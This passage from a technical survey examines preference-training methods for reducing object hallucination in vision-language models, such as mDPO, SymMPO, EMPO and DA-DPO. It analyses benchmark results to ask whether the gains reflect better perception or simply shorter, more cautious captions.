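In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. Both versions did about equally well on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images that GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6, and the version trained without images may have been slightly better. This suggests that the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones in ways the model could learn from the text alone, such as style or the kinds of object they mention.

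However, ordinary DPO, which trains with the images, raised the model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so it isn't surprising that training without them did about as well. The result is good evidence that this model gained little from the images in this dataset, but weaker evidence that DPO in general ignores images.

In *Staying VIGILant*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that DPO rewards a correct answer equally whether the model got it from the image or from its language prior. For example, a model that calls every apple red will do well on most pairs about apples and fail only when the apple is green.

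### Keeping the answer and changing the picture

mDPO adds a second kind of pair to deal with this. It keeps the preferred caption and compares its implicit reward under the original image, $m_w$, with its reward under a damaged one, $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

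If training raises the caption's probability by the same factor for both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. Only a change that depends on the image can lower the loss. mDPO also adds an anchor, a term that penalises the model when the preferred caption becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the example above, the anchor's loss is 0.67 for result A and 0.73 for result B, so training now favours A.

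With both the image pairs and the anchor, the share of Bunny's detailed descriptions that contained a false object fell from 43.0% to 27.0%. The share was 44.3% with ordinary DPO, 40.3% without the image pairs, and 34.3% without the anchor. The model trained with both additions also mentioned fewer real objects, and its coverage on AMBER, a benchmark with detailed object labels, fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

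About half of the overall gain on MMHal-Bench came from one of its eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image. The score in that category rose from 0.83 to 4.17, while the score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

Of the damaged images, a random crop of less than 20% of the original worked best. It usually lacks something the caption mentions, but it may still show the woman and her phone, in which case training makes a true caption less likely. The model might also learn to recognise crops and lower its confidence in any caption of one. Crops are also of little use for teaching the model that an object such as the bench is absent, because it is missing from both the full photograph and the crop.

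Xiao and colleagues' method, VIGIL, leaves the image intact and blocks the text positions' attention to the image tokens in every layer. It then trains the model to make the preferred answer likelier when it can use the image than when it can't. A gate reduces the pressure on answers that already depend on the image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \tanh\bigl|\log \pi(y_w \mid \text{seeing}) - \log \pi(y_w \mid \text{blind})\bigr|$$

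An answer whose probability falls from 3% with the image to 1% without it gets a gate of 0.2, while one that falls only to 2.7% gets 0.9. Xiao and colleagues report that VIGIL matches the best competing methods using a quarter as much preference data.

The gate has one value for the whole answer, though. A caption's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so if "phone" depends strongly on the image, the gate will be small even if the model is guessing "handbag". Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the pressure is also equally weak when an answer is much likelier without the image, which is when the model most needs correcting.

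**The symmetric objective.** Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, found a gap in the mathematics of mDPO and similar methods. $Z(m,x)$ cancels when two captions belong to the same image, but not when one caption belongs to two images. The difference between the rewards should therefore include an extra term:

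$$c = \beta \log Z(m_w,x) - \beta \log Z(m_l,x)$$

mDPO in effect sets $c$ to zero for every pair. This affects how strongly each pair changes the model, but not the direction of the change. If the rest of the difference is 0.18 and $c$ is 1, the pair should have a weight of 0.24, but mDPO gives it 0.46. An error in weighting doesn't seem serious enough to invalidate the method. It is also hard to say what the right weight would be, because human preferences between captions of the same image can't determine $c$. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no preference.

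Liu and colleagues' own method, SymMPO, avoids the problem by comparing two captions under each of two similar images. Suppose image $m$ shows the woman standing and $m'$ shows her on a bench, with accurate captions $y$ and $y'$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(r(m,x,y) - r(m,x,y')\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(r(m',x,y') - r(m',x,y)\bigr)$$

Each bracket involves a single image, so $Z$ cancels. A model can't lower this loss just by becoming less likely to mention benches whatever the image shows. If training shifts its preference towards $y$ by the same amount $d$ for both images, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest at $d = 0$, its value at the start of training. Unlike mDPO, the method also rewards the model for reporting the bench when there is one.

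In practice the images are less closely matched than this. Liu and colleagues pair each image in the dataset with the most similar other image, as measured by the image encoder CLIP. One of their published examples pairs a green forest with rocks and an autumn forest with a fallen log, so a model could choose the right caption from the season alone.

They compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the same 21,400 images and requests.

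| | Before training | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions with a false object | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Accuracy on AMBER's questions | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on HallusionBench | 41.7% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |

SymMPO did best on all three sets of questions, and mDPO beat ordinary DPO on two of them. But ordinary DPO did best on descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because of their labels, which came from machine-written captions that often missed fine detail. Ordinary DPO may also have made the descriptions less complete.

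SymMPO's advantage comes only partly from the symmetric comparison. Removing that comparison raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 50.0%, while removing the anchor raised it to 59.4%.

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. One model misread the bus number 727 as 720 while its attention was on the digits. When the researchers used LLaVA-1.5's own attention to locate and enlarge the relevant region, its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 49.3% to 58.1%. They conclude that many hallucinations come from failing to rely on visual evidence the model has already perceived.

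But enlarging a region also gives the image encoder more patches of it, so a model that answers correctly after enlargement may not have been able to perceive the detail before. The gains were also largest on tests of reading text, where resolution matters most, so the results fit a failure of perception at least as well.

Their method, oriented pickup preference optimization, ranks the same accurate answer under three versions of the image. The answer should be most likely when the relevant region is enlarged, less likely with the original image, and least likely when noise covers the image. Other terms give extra weight to the words that differ between the preferred and rejected answers, and limit drift from the reference model. Because the three images differ, Liu and colleagues' objection about $Z$ applies here too.

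On AMBER, the method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 40.4% to 14.9%. It also raised coverage from 50.1% to 59.3%, so the model didn't improve by describing less of each image. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had less room to improve, the share fell from 21.1% to 19.2%, compared with 20.5% for ordinary DPO. On KIE-HVQA, another test of reading text, every form of preference training lowered accuracy, which fell from 43.5% to 31.6% with oriented pickup and to 29.0% with ordinary DPO. Zou and colleagues attribute this partly to the test's long instructions, which small models may follow less well after such training.

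One check casts doubt on the paper's explanation of why the method works. Randomly shifting the attention maps made training enlarge irrelevant regions, yet the share of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions with a false object still fell from 11.3% to 7.5%. With unshifted maps, it fell to 4.3%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on enlarging the relevant regions.

### Who decides which caption is better

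All these methods need someone or something to choose the preferred caption. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used human annotators, who corrected the false parts of a model's answers instead of ranking whole answers. Two answers are hard to rank when one contains a wrong number and the other mentions a chair that isn't there, and a model trained on rankings may learn to copy irrelevant features such as length. A corrected answer differs from the original only where the original was wrong. The researchers collected about 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each, and gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others during training.

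Human judges found hallucinations in 74.7% of the base model's answers and 55.5% of the trained model's. About half of this improvement came from a preliminary step, fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions with human-written answers, which alone lowered the figure to 65.1%.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the model still invented objects that suit a scene. In street scenes, its hallucination rate for common street objects was 4.6%, compared with 2.3% over all scenes. For LLaVA-1.5, the rates were 28.0% and 20.6%. They stress that the gap in percentage points is much smaller for their model, but its relative increase is larger because the rate doubled. In living rooms, its relative increase was smaller than LLaVA-1.5's. The training made invented objects much rarer, but it isn't clear that it weakened the scene's influence on which objects the model invents.

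Human corrections are slow and expensive, so later datasets mostly use stronger models as judges. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes VLFeedback and Silkie, which collect answers from several vision-language models and compare them for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. For SymMPO, Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote a detailed caption of each image, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the claims in other answers by whether they matched the caption. Any mistake in the caption could therefore lead to a wrong label. *Learning What Matters* (2026) notes that most existing datasets still rank whole answers or contain only sparse corrections, which makes it hard to separate perception errors from reasoning errors.

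CHAIR-DPO, a method from Compagnoni and colleagues, uses an object detector as a cheaper judge of which of two answers mentions fewer objects that aren't in the image. A detector can check only the kinds of object it was built to find, and it ignores colours and most relations between objects.

A developer can also have a model judge its own answers. Many methods now sample both captions in each pair from the model being trained, so that the pairs contain mistakes it actually makes, but they still use another model to choose between the two captions.

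| Judge | Evidence about the picture | Evidence about what the trained model can make out |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | they look at it | none |
| A stronger model | usually better than the trained model's | none |
| An object detector | good for objects on its list | none |
| The trained model itself | limited by its own perception | some, mixed with its language prior |

### True details that the model cannot make out

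A correct label records what is in the image, which may be more than the model can perceive. Suppose a model's internal states are the same whether or not a small mouse lies beside a laptop. In a share $p$ of the training photographs of laptops there is a mouse, and the labels prefer the caption that mentions it. In the rest, they prefer the caption that leaves it out. Every label is correct, but the model can't respond to the two kinds of photograph differently, so training has to settle on a compromise. The average DPO loss is lowest when

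$$\frac{\pi(\text{mouse})}{\pi(\text{no mouse})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{mouse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{no mouse})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the model originally chose between the two captions at random and 60% of the photographs show a mouse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the mDPO and SymMPO experiments, the odds that the model reports a mouse become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. It will then report a mouse 98% of the time and be wrong about 40% of the time. If only 40% of the photographs show a mouse, it will report one 2% of the time and omit nearly all the mice that are present.

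Correct labels can thus teach a model either to guess or to keep silent, depending on which is right slightly more often. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and a higher $\beta$ makes the effect milder. With $\beta = 0.5$, the model in the first case would report a mouse 69% of the time. But no value of $\beta$ would teach it to say that it can't tell, because neither caption says so. Tests that give no credit for abstaining create a similar problem.

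If annotators correct false mentions of objects but don't add missing ones, their corrections can teach a model not to mention a mouse even when most photographs show one. Whenever the two descriptions in a pair differ over whether to mention a mouse, the preferred description is the one that leaves it out.

Two experiments suggest that detailed training captions encourage guessing. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 descriptions written by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's F1 on POPE fell below its original 85.9% and fell further as they added data, although Qwen scored 88.9%. The fine-tuned model also invented more objects in its descriptions. In one example, Qwen mentioned a floor lamp and a mouse near a laptop, while the fine-tuned LLaVA invented a mirror and a poster.

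Yu and colleagues had found something similar when they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V. The share of answers with an invented object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. But the model also mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, so much of the rise may reflect longer answers. Length can't explain LLaVA's lower score on POPE, but training only on long descriptions might have made it worse at yes-or-no questions. Both experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on the stronger model's text, and training on comparisons between pairs of answers might have a weaker effect.

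True labels can also improve perception. If the encoder's vectors contain some trace of the mouse, or if training changes the encoder too, a preference for descriptions that mention the mouse may teach the model to detect it. The model has to make the compromise above only when no change that training can make would let it distinguish the two photographs.

### Labels that match the model's perception

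To avoid teaching the model to guess or to stay silent, a developer would have to assign the same preferred answer to any two photographs the model can't tell apart.

| Beside the laptop | Can the model tell? | Preferred description |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse | yes | mentions the mouse |
| No mouse | yes | leaves it out, or denies it if asked |
| A mouse | no | leaves it out, or says that it is unclear if asked |
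| No mouse | no | leaves it out, or says that it is unclear if asked |

The labels would therefore need information about the model as well as the image, and the developer would have to update them as the model improved.

A crude approach is to drop whole tasks. The preference dataset *VaPR* (2025) leaves out questions about reading text, citing earlier findings that these depend on high resolution and fine visual perception. But this also discards questions about large print that a model could read easily.

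*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnowAda, a method that fits captions to a particular model detail by detail. KnowAda turns a detailed caption into questions, has the model answer each one several times, and treats a detail as unknown if too many of the answers are wrong. A language model then edits the unknown details out of the caption. For example, when a model couldn't count the limousines under a monorail, "three limousines" became "vehicles". Only about half of the unknown questions were common to all three models tested, so a single edited dataset would not suit every model.

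The edited captions were used for ordinary fine-tuning, though they could also serve as preferred answers in DPO. With the strictest setting, human judges found that 17% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's statements were false, compared with 33% after training on the original captions. Its descriptions were also half as long and covered 32% of the reference details instead of 48%.

A control experiment suggests that KnowAda reduced false statements mostly by shortening the captions, and that matching them to what the model knows contributed little. Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random until the captions were as short as KnowAda's. An automatic judge then found 34.7% of the statements false with random removal, compared with 33.7% with KnowAda and 47.2% with the original captions. KnowAda covered slightly more of the details than random removal did, at 25.8% against 23.9%.

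Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, has the model check its own descriptions. Like Wang and Lai, they found that a model often rejects objects it invented when asked about them separately. Deleting the rejected objects cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%. They asked the model only about invented objects, so the result doesn't show how many real objects it would also have rejected.

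OSCAR builds descriptions sentence by sentence and explores many possible continuations. The model scores each sentence by its own estimate of the probability that the sentence mentions nothing absent from the image. The score rises by up to one point for the quality of the complete description, but only if every object the description mentions is in the photograph's human labels. A sentence with an estimated probability of 0.90 therefore scores 1.70 if it leads to an accurate description of quality 8 out of 10, while a sentence with 0.95 scores only 0.95 if it leads to a description with an invented bench. OSCAR then pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring descriptions for DPO and repeats the process with the updated model.

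This comes close to the table above, because a true detail earns less reward if the model can't confirm it. But the self-check can't distinguish seeing a mouse from expecting one beside a laptop, so a confident guess that happens to be true still earns the full reward. Chen and colleagues' quality score also covers consistency, fluency and redundancy but not completeness, so a very short description could score well.

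A stricter check would be to apply the test for indifference described earlier, by editing the mouse out of the photograph and seeing whether the model becomes less likely to mention it. VIGIL and oriented pickup already measure how an answer's probability changes with the visual evidence, but they use the result to make the model depend more on the image, not to decide which details it should mention.

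## What preference training changes and what it leaves alone

Preference training usually makes a model report fewer false objects, whichever labels and loss the developer chooses. That reduction alone doesn't show that the model perceives images better, because it may just mention fewer objects overall, or it may have learned to avoid the word "lamp" when captioning desks.

### Three training experiments

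To train LLaVA-1.5-7B with CHAIR-DPO, Compagnoni and colleagues discarded pairs of answers with equal CHAIR scores, nearly 90% of the total, and used the remaining 70,000 or so. The results reported earlier, with a false object in 14.7% of descriptions and coverage of 46.6%, are for $\beta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.5$, which keeps the model closer to its original state, 18.4% of descriptions had a false object and coverage was 48.7%. Raising $\beta$ therefore increased both numbers, much as changing a threshold would.

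The training changed LLaVA-1.5's scores on other tests only slightly. Its score on MMMU's college-level questions rose from 34.2% to 35.2%, while its score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, fell from 56.4% to 54.7%. The scores of LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer related model, fell more, from 39.4% to 36.8% on MMMU and from 61.8% to 59.0% on AI2D.

**EMPO**, introduced by Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, trains the same model on three kinds of pair. The first is the usual pair of answers. The second changes the user's request. The third keeps the answer but uses an image generator to remove or replace some of the objects in the picture, so the model learns to assign a lower probability to "there is a lamp" when the lamp is gone. This comes closer to teaching the model when an object is absent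 than the random crops described in the previous section.

On Object HalBench, a captioning test based on CHAIR, 52.3% of the original model's captions contained a false object. Ordinary DPO cut this to 19.1% and EMPO to 7.2%, using preference data from the same source. Without the edited pictures, EMPO's figure was 10.8%. With a different dataset, ordinary DPO reached only 48.9% and EMPO 38.1%, so the choice of data mattered more than the method. The paper's introduction gives EMPO's reduction compared with DPO as 85.9%, but that is the reduction from the original model. Compared with DPO, the reduction is 63%.

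The main results include neither recall nor caption length. EMPO's score on MMHal-Bench, which also rewards informative answers, rose from 2.36 to 3.21, so the gain probably didn't come only from saying less. Its score on the perception part of MME, a general test, fell by 7%.

EMPO also raised accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 73.5% to 82.4%, and F1 from 77.7% to 87.7%. These figures allow a check on the answer threshold. If $a$ is the accuracy, the answers that F1 counts as correct positives make up this share of all answers:

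$$\frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

After EMPO training, correct answers to one kind of question, presumably those where the answer is "no", rose from 46% to 63%, while correct answers to the other kind fell from 27% to 20%. A stricter threshold for answering "yes" would have the same effect, although sensitivity may have risen too. Calculating $d'$, the measure of sensitivity, would also require the number of questions of each kind.

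*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that treats easy and difficult preference pairs differently, using three models trained on 180,000 pairs. GQA and SEED-Bench, in the last two columns, test general understanding of images.

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
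| with DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| with DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9% | 52.4% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| with DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
| with DA-DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 75.8% |
| with DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% | 73.7% |
| with DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 75.6% |

Preference training made both LLaVA-1.5 models mention more of what was in the picture, so it doesn't always teach a model to leave things out. After ordinary DPO, the larger model also hallucinated in more of its descriptions. LLaVA-OneVision, which started with much higher coverage, mentioned less after training on the same data.

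Ordinary DPO lowered every GQA and SEED-Bench score. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 lost almost 17 points on GQA, but its F1 on POPE fell only from 85.8% to 84.3%, so it had hardly lost the ability to recognise objects. GQA calls for short answers, and training on longer ones may have hurt the model's score there. The drop also depends on the dataset, since GQA fell by only one or two points after training on about 10,000 pairs from either of two other sources.

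Qiu and colleagues think ordinary DPO spends too much effort on pairs that are easy to tell apart. They estimate how easy each pair is using CLIP and LLaVA, and convert the estimate into a multiplier $\hat\beta$ between 1 (hard) and 2 (easy). If the preferred answer already leads by a reward of $m$, the pair's influence on training is proportional to

$$\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$$

When $m = 0$, this is 1 for the easiest pair and 0.5 for the hardest. When $m = 2$, it is 0.04 for the easiest pair and 0.12 for the hardest. Easy pairs therefore have more influence at first but lose it sooner.

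DA-DPO clearly reduced the damage, but the evidence for the researchers' explanation is mixed. When they removed the easiest half of the pairs and used ordinary DPO, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 improved from 45.3% to 56.3% on GQA but fell from 57.7% to 52.2% on SEED-Bench. The result can also depend on which models estimate the difficulty. With one of the four combinations they tried, DA-DPO scored 56.2% on SEED-Bench, lower than ordinary DPO.

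### The case that only reporting changes

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had preference-trained: CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V, CSR and HA-DPO. RLAIF-V learned from the judgements of open-source models, CSR from its own scores combined with CLIP's, and HA-DPO from rejected answers that contained deliberate errors.

Lee tested how much of the trained models' improvement the original model could match just by ending its captions earlier. Models tend to name invented objects late in a caption, so these usually make up a smaller share of the objects named in a shorter one. Lee raised the score of the token that ends a caption until the original model's recall matched that of each trained model. This does not change how the model processes the picture. The table gives the results for 500 photographs.

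| | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | Recall | Words per caption | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of the original model at about the same recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 14.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 7.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 6.3% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 6.8% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 10.6% |

CHAIR-DPO cut the rate by 10.5 points, and early stopping alone cut it by 8.1, or 77% as much. Early stopping achieved 61% of the reduction from RLAIF-V and 86% of the reduction from CSR. On a second set of 500 photographs, it achieved 61% of the reduction from CHAIR-DPO, 58% from RLAIF-V and 74% from CSR. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over early stopping on either set.

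Some improvement remains at equal recall, especially for RLAIF-V. The trained models name fewer kinds of object in a text of about the usual length, rather than stopping early. Their captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's at the same recall, and RLAIF-V's are slightly longer than the original model's were before Lee shortened them.

When Lee made the RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR models continue writing, they recovered at most 9% of the recall they had lost on these photographs. About 95% of the objects they added were of kinds their captions had already named. Yet the original model's captions named almost half of the kinds of object that were in the photographs but that the trained models had missed.

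Lee's POPE results help show whether the trained models no longer recognised these objects or just left them out. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so we can work out the hit and false alarm rates from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers, then use those rates to calculate sensitivity ($d'$) and bias ($c$). These are the results for the adversarial questions.

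| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% | 8.8% | 2.16 | +0.27 |
| RLAIF-V | 66.3% | 2.9% | 2.32 | +0.74 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.1% | 7.5% | 2.18 | +0.35 |
| CSR | 78.8% | 8.6% | 2.17 | +0.28 |
| HA-DPO | 74.9% | 7.5% | 2.11 | +0.38 |

CHAIR-DPO's recall in captions fell by 15 points, but its hit rate on POPE fell by only two. When asked about objects, the model still recognised nearly as many as before and falsely confirmed nearly as many absent ones. Most of what it learned about captions didn't carry over to questions. These results give little support to Compagnoni and colleagues' claim that their training makes the model aware of which objects are missing.

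Sensitivity ($d'$) appears to rise from 2.16 in the original model to 2.32 in RLAIF-V, but the increase probably comes from the formula. Lee raised the original model's threshold for answering "yes" until it gave that answer as often as RLAIF-V did. Its accuracy was then 0.17 points higher than RLAIF-V's, and the two models agreed on 96.5% of the questions. At that threshold, the original model's $d'$ would be about 2.35. Sensitivity shouldn't change with the threshold, so the bell curves that the formula assumes must fit this model's evidence imperfectly. RLAIF-V seems to be no better than the original at distinguishing present objects from absent ones on this test.

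Thresholds can also move without any training. Kim and colleagues measured a 31.2% false alarm rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial questions, compared with Lee's 8.8%. Their figures give a $c$ of −0.42, which is further from Lee's value for the same model than RLAIF-V's $c$ is. The difference may come from the wording of the questions or the way the researchers read the answers.

Training can also shift the threshold the other way. POVID, another version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee examined, answered "yes" to 48.3% of the adversarial questions, up from 43.9%. The share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 47.2% to 58.0%.

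Lee's picture-swapping experiment is the best evidence that some preference training changes word probabilities regardless of the picture. Lee took the original model's captions and measured how much each trained model changed the probability of every object word in them. CHAIR-DPO made invented objects about 1.7 times less likely relative to real ones. When Lee replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, the factor was still 1.7. CHAIR-DPO had apparently learned which objects captions tend to get wrong, and applied this whatever the picture showed. CSR and HA-DPO separated invented objects from real ones less strongly, and this effect didn't depend on having the right picture either.

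The trade-off also appears without training. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) examined six methods that change how a model generates its answer without changing its weights. Methods that lowered hallucination rates also tended to lower recall, visual coverage or detail.

Lee's evidence comes from one 2023 model, LLaVA-1.5, and one request for a detailed description, and it covers only objects. CHAIR-DPO and EMPO also used LLaVA-1.5 for their main results, as did much of the work in earlier sections. Newer models might respond differently, partly because they have fewer obvious errors to remove. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports average reductions in hallucination of 13.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 21.7% for InternVL3.5-8B and 24.5% for Kimi-VL-A3B. It also reports better general vision-language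 performance, which leaving objects out would not explain. But these models are small too, and nobody has published a test like Lee's on a frontier model.

### The case that perception improves

Which objects RLAIF-V suppressed depended heavily on the picture. With the right photographs, it made real objects in the original captions about 15 times less likely and invented ones about 1,000 times less likely, so the reduction was about 67 times larger for invented objects. With unrelated photographs, it was only 2.3 times larger.

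Since the trained model's sensitivity on POPE hardly changed, the most likely explanation is that its captions now make more use of visual evidence that the original model could already use to answer questions. That would be a real improvement in grounding, but it wouldn't require the model to extract anything new from the image.

More direct evidence of better perception comes from the image encoder. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) built vision-language models from Qwen2.5 language models and several encoders. They trained one copy of each with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs, and another by ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. Both methods could change every part of the model.

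When the encoders were tested without the language model, a linear probe on one of them classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, 1.8 points more accurately after DPO than after fine-tuning. Probes that labelled each patch of a picture by what it showed also did better after DPO, by 1.1 points for one encoder. Shorter captions or a stricter answer threshold can't raise these scores, so DPO must have affected the visual features themselves.

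Song and colleagues also froze the encoders and attached each to a fresh language model. The table shows average scores on 16 tests.

| Encoder | Original | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1, 400 million parameters | 50.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 52.4% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| SigLIP 2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9% | 55.4% | 56.7% |

Both trained versions had first learned from about three million ordinary examples, so preferences don't account for the full gain over the original encoder. The difference between the last two columns, 1.0 to 1.3 points, is a better estimate of what DPO added. That comparison isn't quite equal either, because DPO also used the rejected answers and fine-tuning didn't.

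When Song and colleagues increased the amount of training data, ImageNet accuracy rose with DPO but not with fine-tuning, which suggests that DPO improved the encoder. A comparison with fine-tuning can't show this by itself, since fine-tuning might have made the encoder worse. The tests cover reading, recognition and spatial judgement, but not how often the models invent objects, so we don't know whether the better features led to fewer invented objects.

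In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-VL-3B through reinforcement learning in four simple environments, including a grid of ice with holes to avoid. They used GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns to favor the more successful attempts. The model was rewarded for completing the task. The researchers also asked it questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contained. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points with reinforcement learning but did not improve with fine-tuning on expert examples.

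They also trained probes at 11 points during training to read the answers from the model's internal states. On the ice maps, the encoder probe stayed between 66% and 69%. A probe on layer 17, about halfway through the language model, rose from 81% to 92%, and one on the last layer rose from 81% to 86%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the layer 17 probe rose from 48% to 64%, while the encoder probe again stayed roughly level.

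Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's use of visual information but not its perception. Their encoder probe is weak evidence that perception did not improve. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so if a probe on layer 17 of the language model can recover the correct number of holes 81% of the time, the encoder must already supply much of the information needed to count them. The encoder probe missed some of that information, so it could also have missed an improvement.

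The conclusion also depends on what "perception" means. If layer 17 represents the number of holes more clearly after training, functional perception has improved, even if the encoder never changed. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) supports treating the middle layers of the language model as part of vision. Its interventions showed that most visual functions occur in the early and middle layers and most reasoning in the late ones.

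Zhang and colleagues suggest that greater attention to images explains part of the gain. During training, attention per image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average for all tokens. To test whether such a shift helps, they added a constant to the image tokens' attention scores in the later layers of the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the ice maps and from 25.0% to 27.9% on Sokoban. Adding the constant to the text tokens' scores instead lowered accuracy on both tasks.

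These are small effects on small tests. The percentages for the ice maps are consistent with a test of 180 images, which would make the gain nine more correct answers. Still, the intervention shows that the untrained model had usable visual information it wasn't fully using.

In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), it made relatively little difference whether the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B was frozen, trained throughout, or trained in only some stages. This suggests that better encoders were not the main source of improvement. Teaching perception and reasoning in separate stages had a clearer effect. With the encoder frozen, the model averaged 68.6% when it learned them separately and 66.9% when it learned them together, but its POPE accuracy was 87.4% both times.

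At the opposite extreme, Li and colleagues reduced false objects in captions by retraining only the output layer. At least some of the gains therefore do not require changing the encoder, though Song and colleagues' results suggest that changing it can add to them. No published experiment has trained the encoder alone, the language model alone and the output layer alone on the same preference pairs and compared sensitivity.

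### Rewards for visual answers that a computer can check

Preference data shows which of two captions is better, but often not which detail makes it better. *ViCrit* (2025) trains models on a narrower task. It inserts a small visual error into a human-written caption, such as a wrong colour, and rewards the model for finding the exact words that are wrong. A program can check the answer, and a model can't earn the reward by describing less.

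At 72 billion parameters, the trained model had a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 21.0% and a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 3.9%, the lowest of the models in the comparison. More reserved captions could explain those scores. The stronger evidence is that accuracy also rose by 4.5 points on VLMs Are Blind, a test with simple shapes, by 4.9 on visual mathematics and by 3.9 on charts. Only 7% of the training captions described mathematical or abstract images, and 10% described charts or documents.

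*ViCrit* takes this as evidence that the model learned a general way of looking at images. That is plausible, since shorter descriptions wouldn't make a model better at reading charts. Better reasoning might explain some of the gain in mathematics, but it is less likely to explain the gain on tests with simple shapes. Of the training results here, this is probably the best evidence that learning from one kind of visual error can help with other kinds of image.

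Rewarding only the final answer to a visual problem works less well. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that such rewards depend more on reasoning than on perception. Suppose a model reads a picture correctly 90% of the time and then reasons correctly 50% of the time. If it needs both to get the answer right, it will succeed 45% of the time. It will have read the picture correctly in 82% of its failures, so the training penalises good perception along with bad reasoning.

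Adding a separate reward for perception improved the model's overall performance. When a stronger model judged perception, the results were nearly as good as with true labels, and clearly better than when the trained model judged itself. The weaker results from self-judging are a reason for caution about methods such as OSCAR, which rely on a model's checks of its own descriptions.

### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

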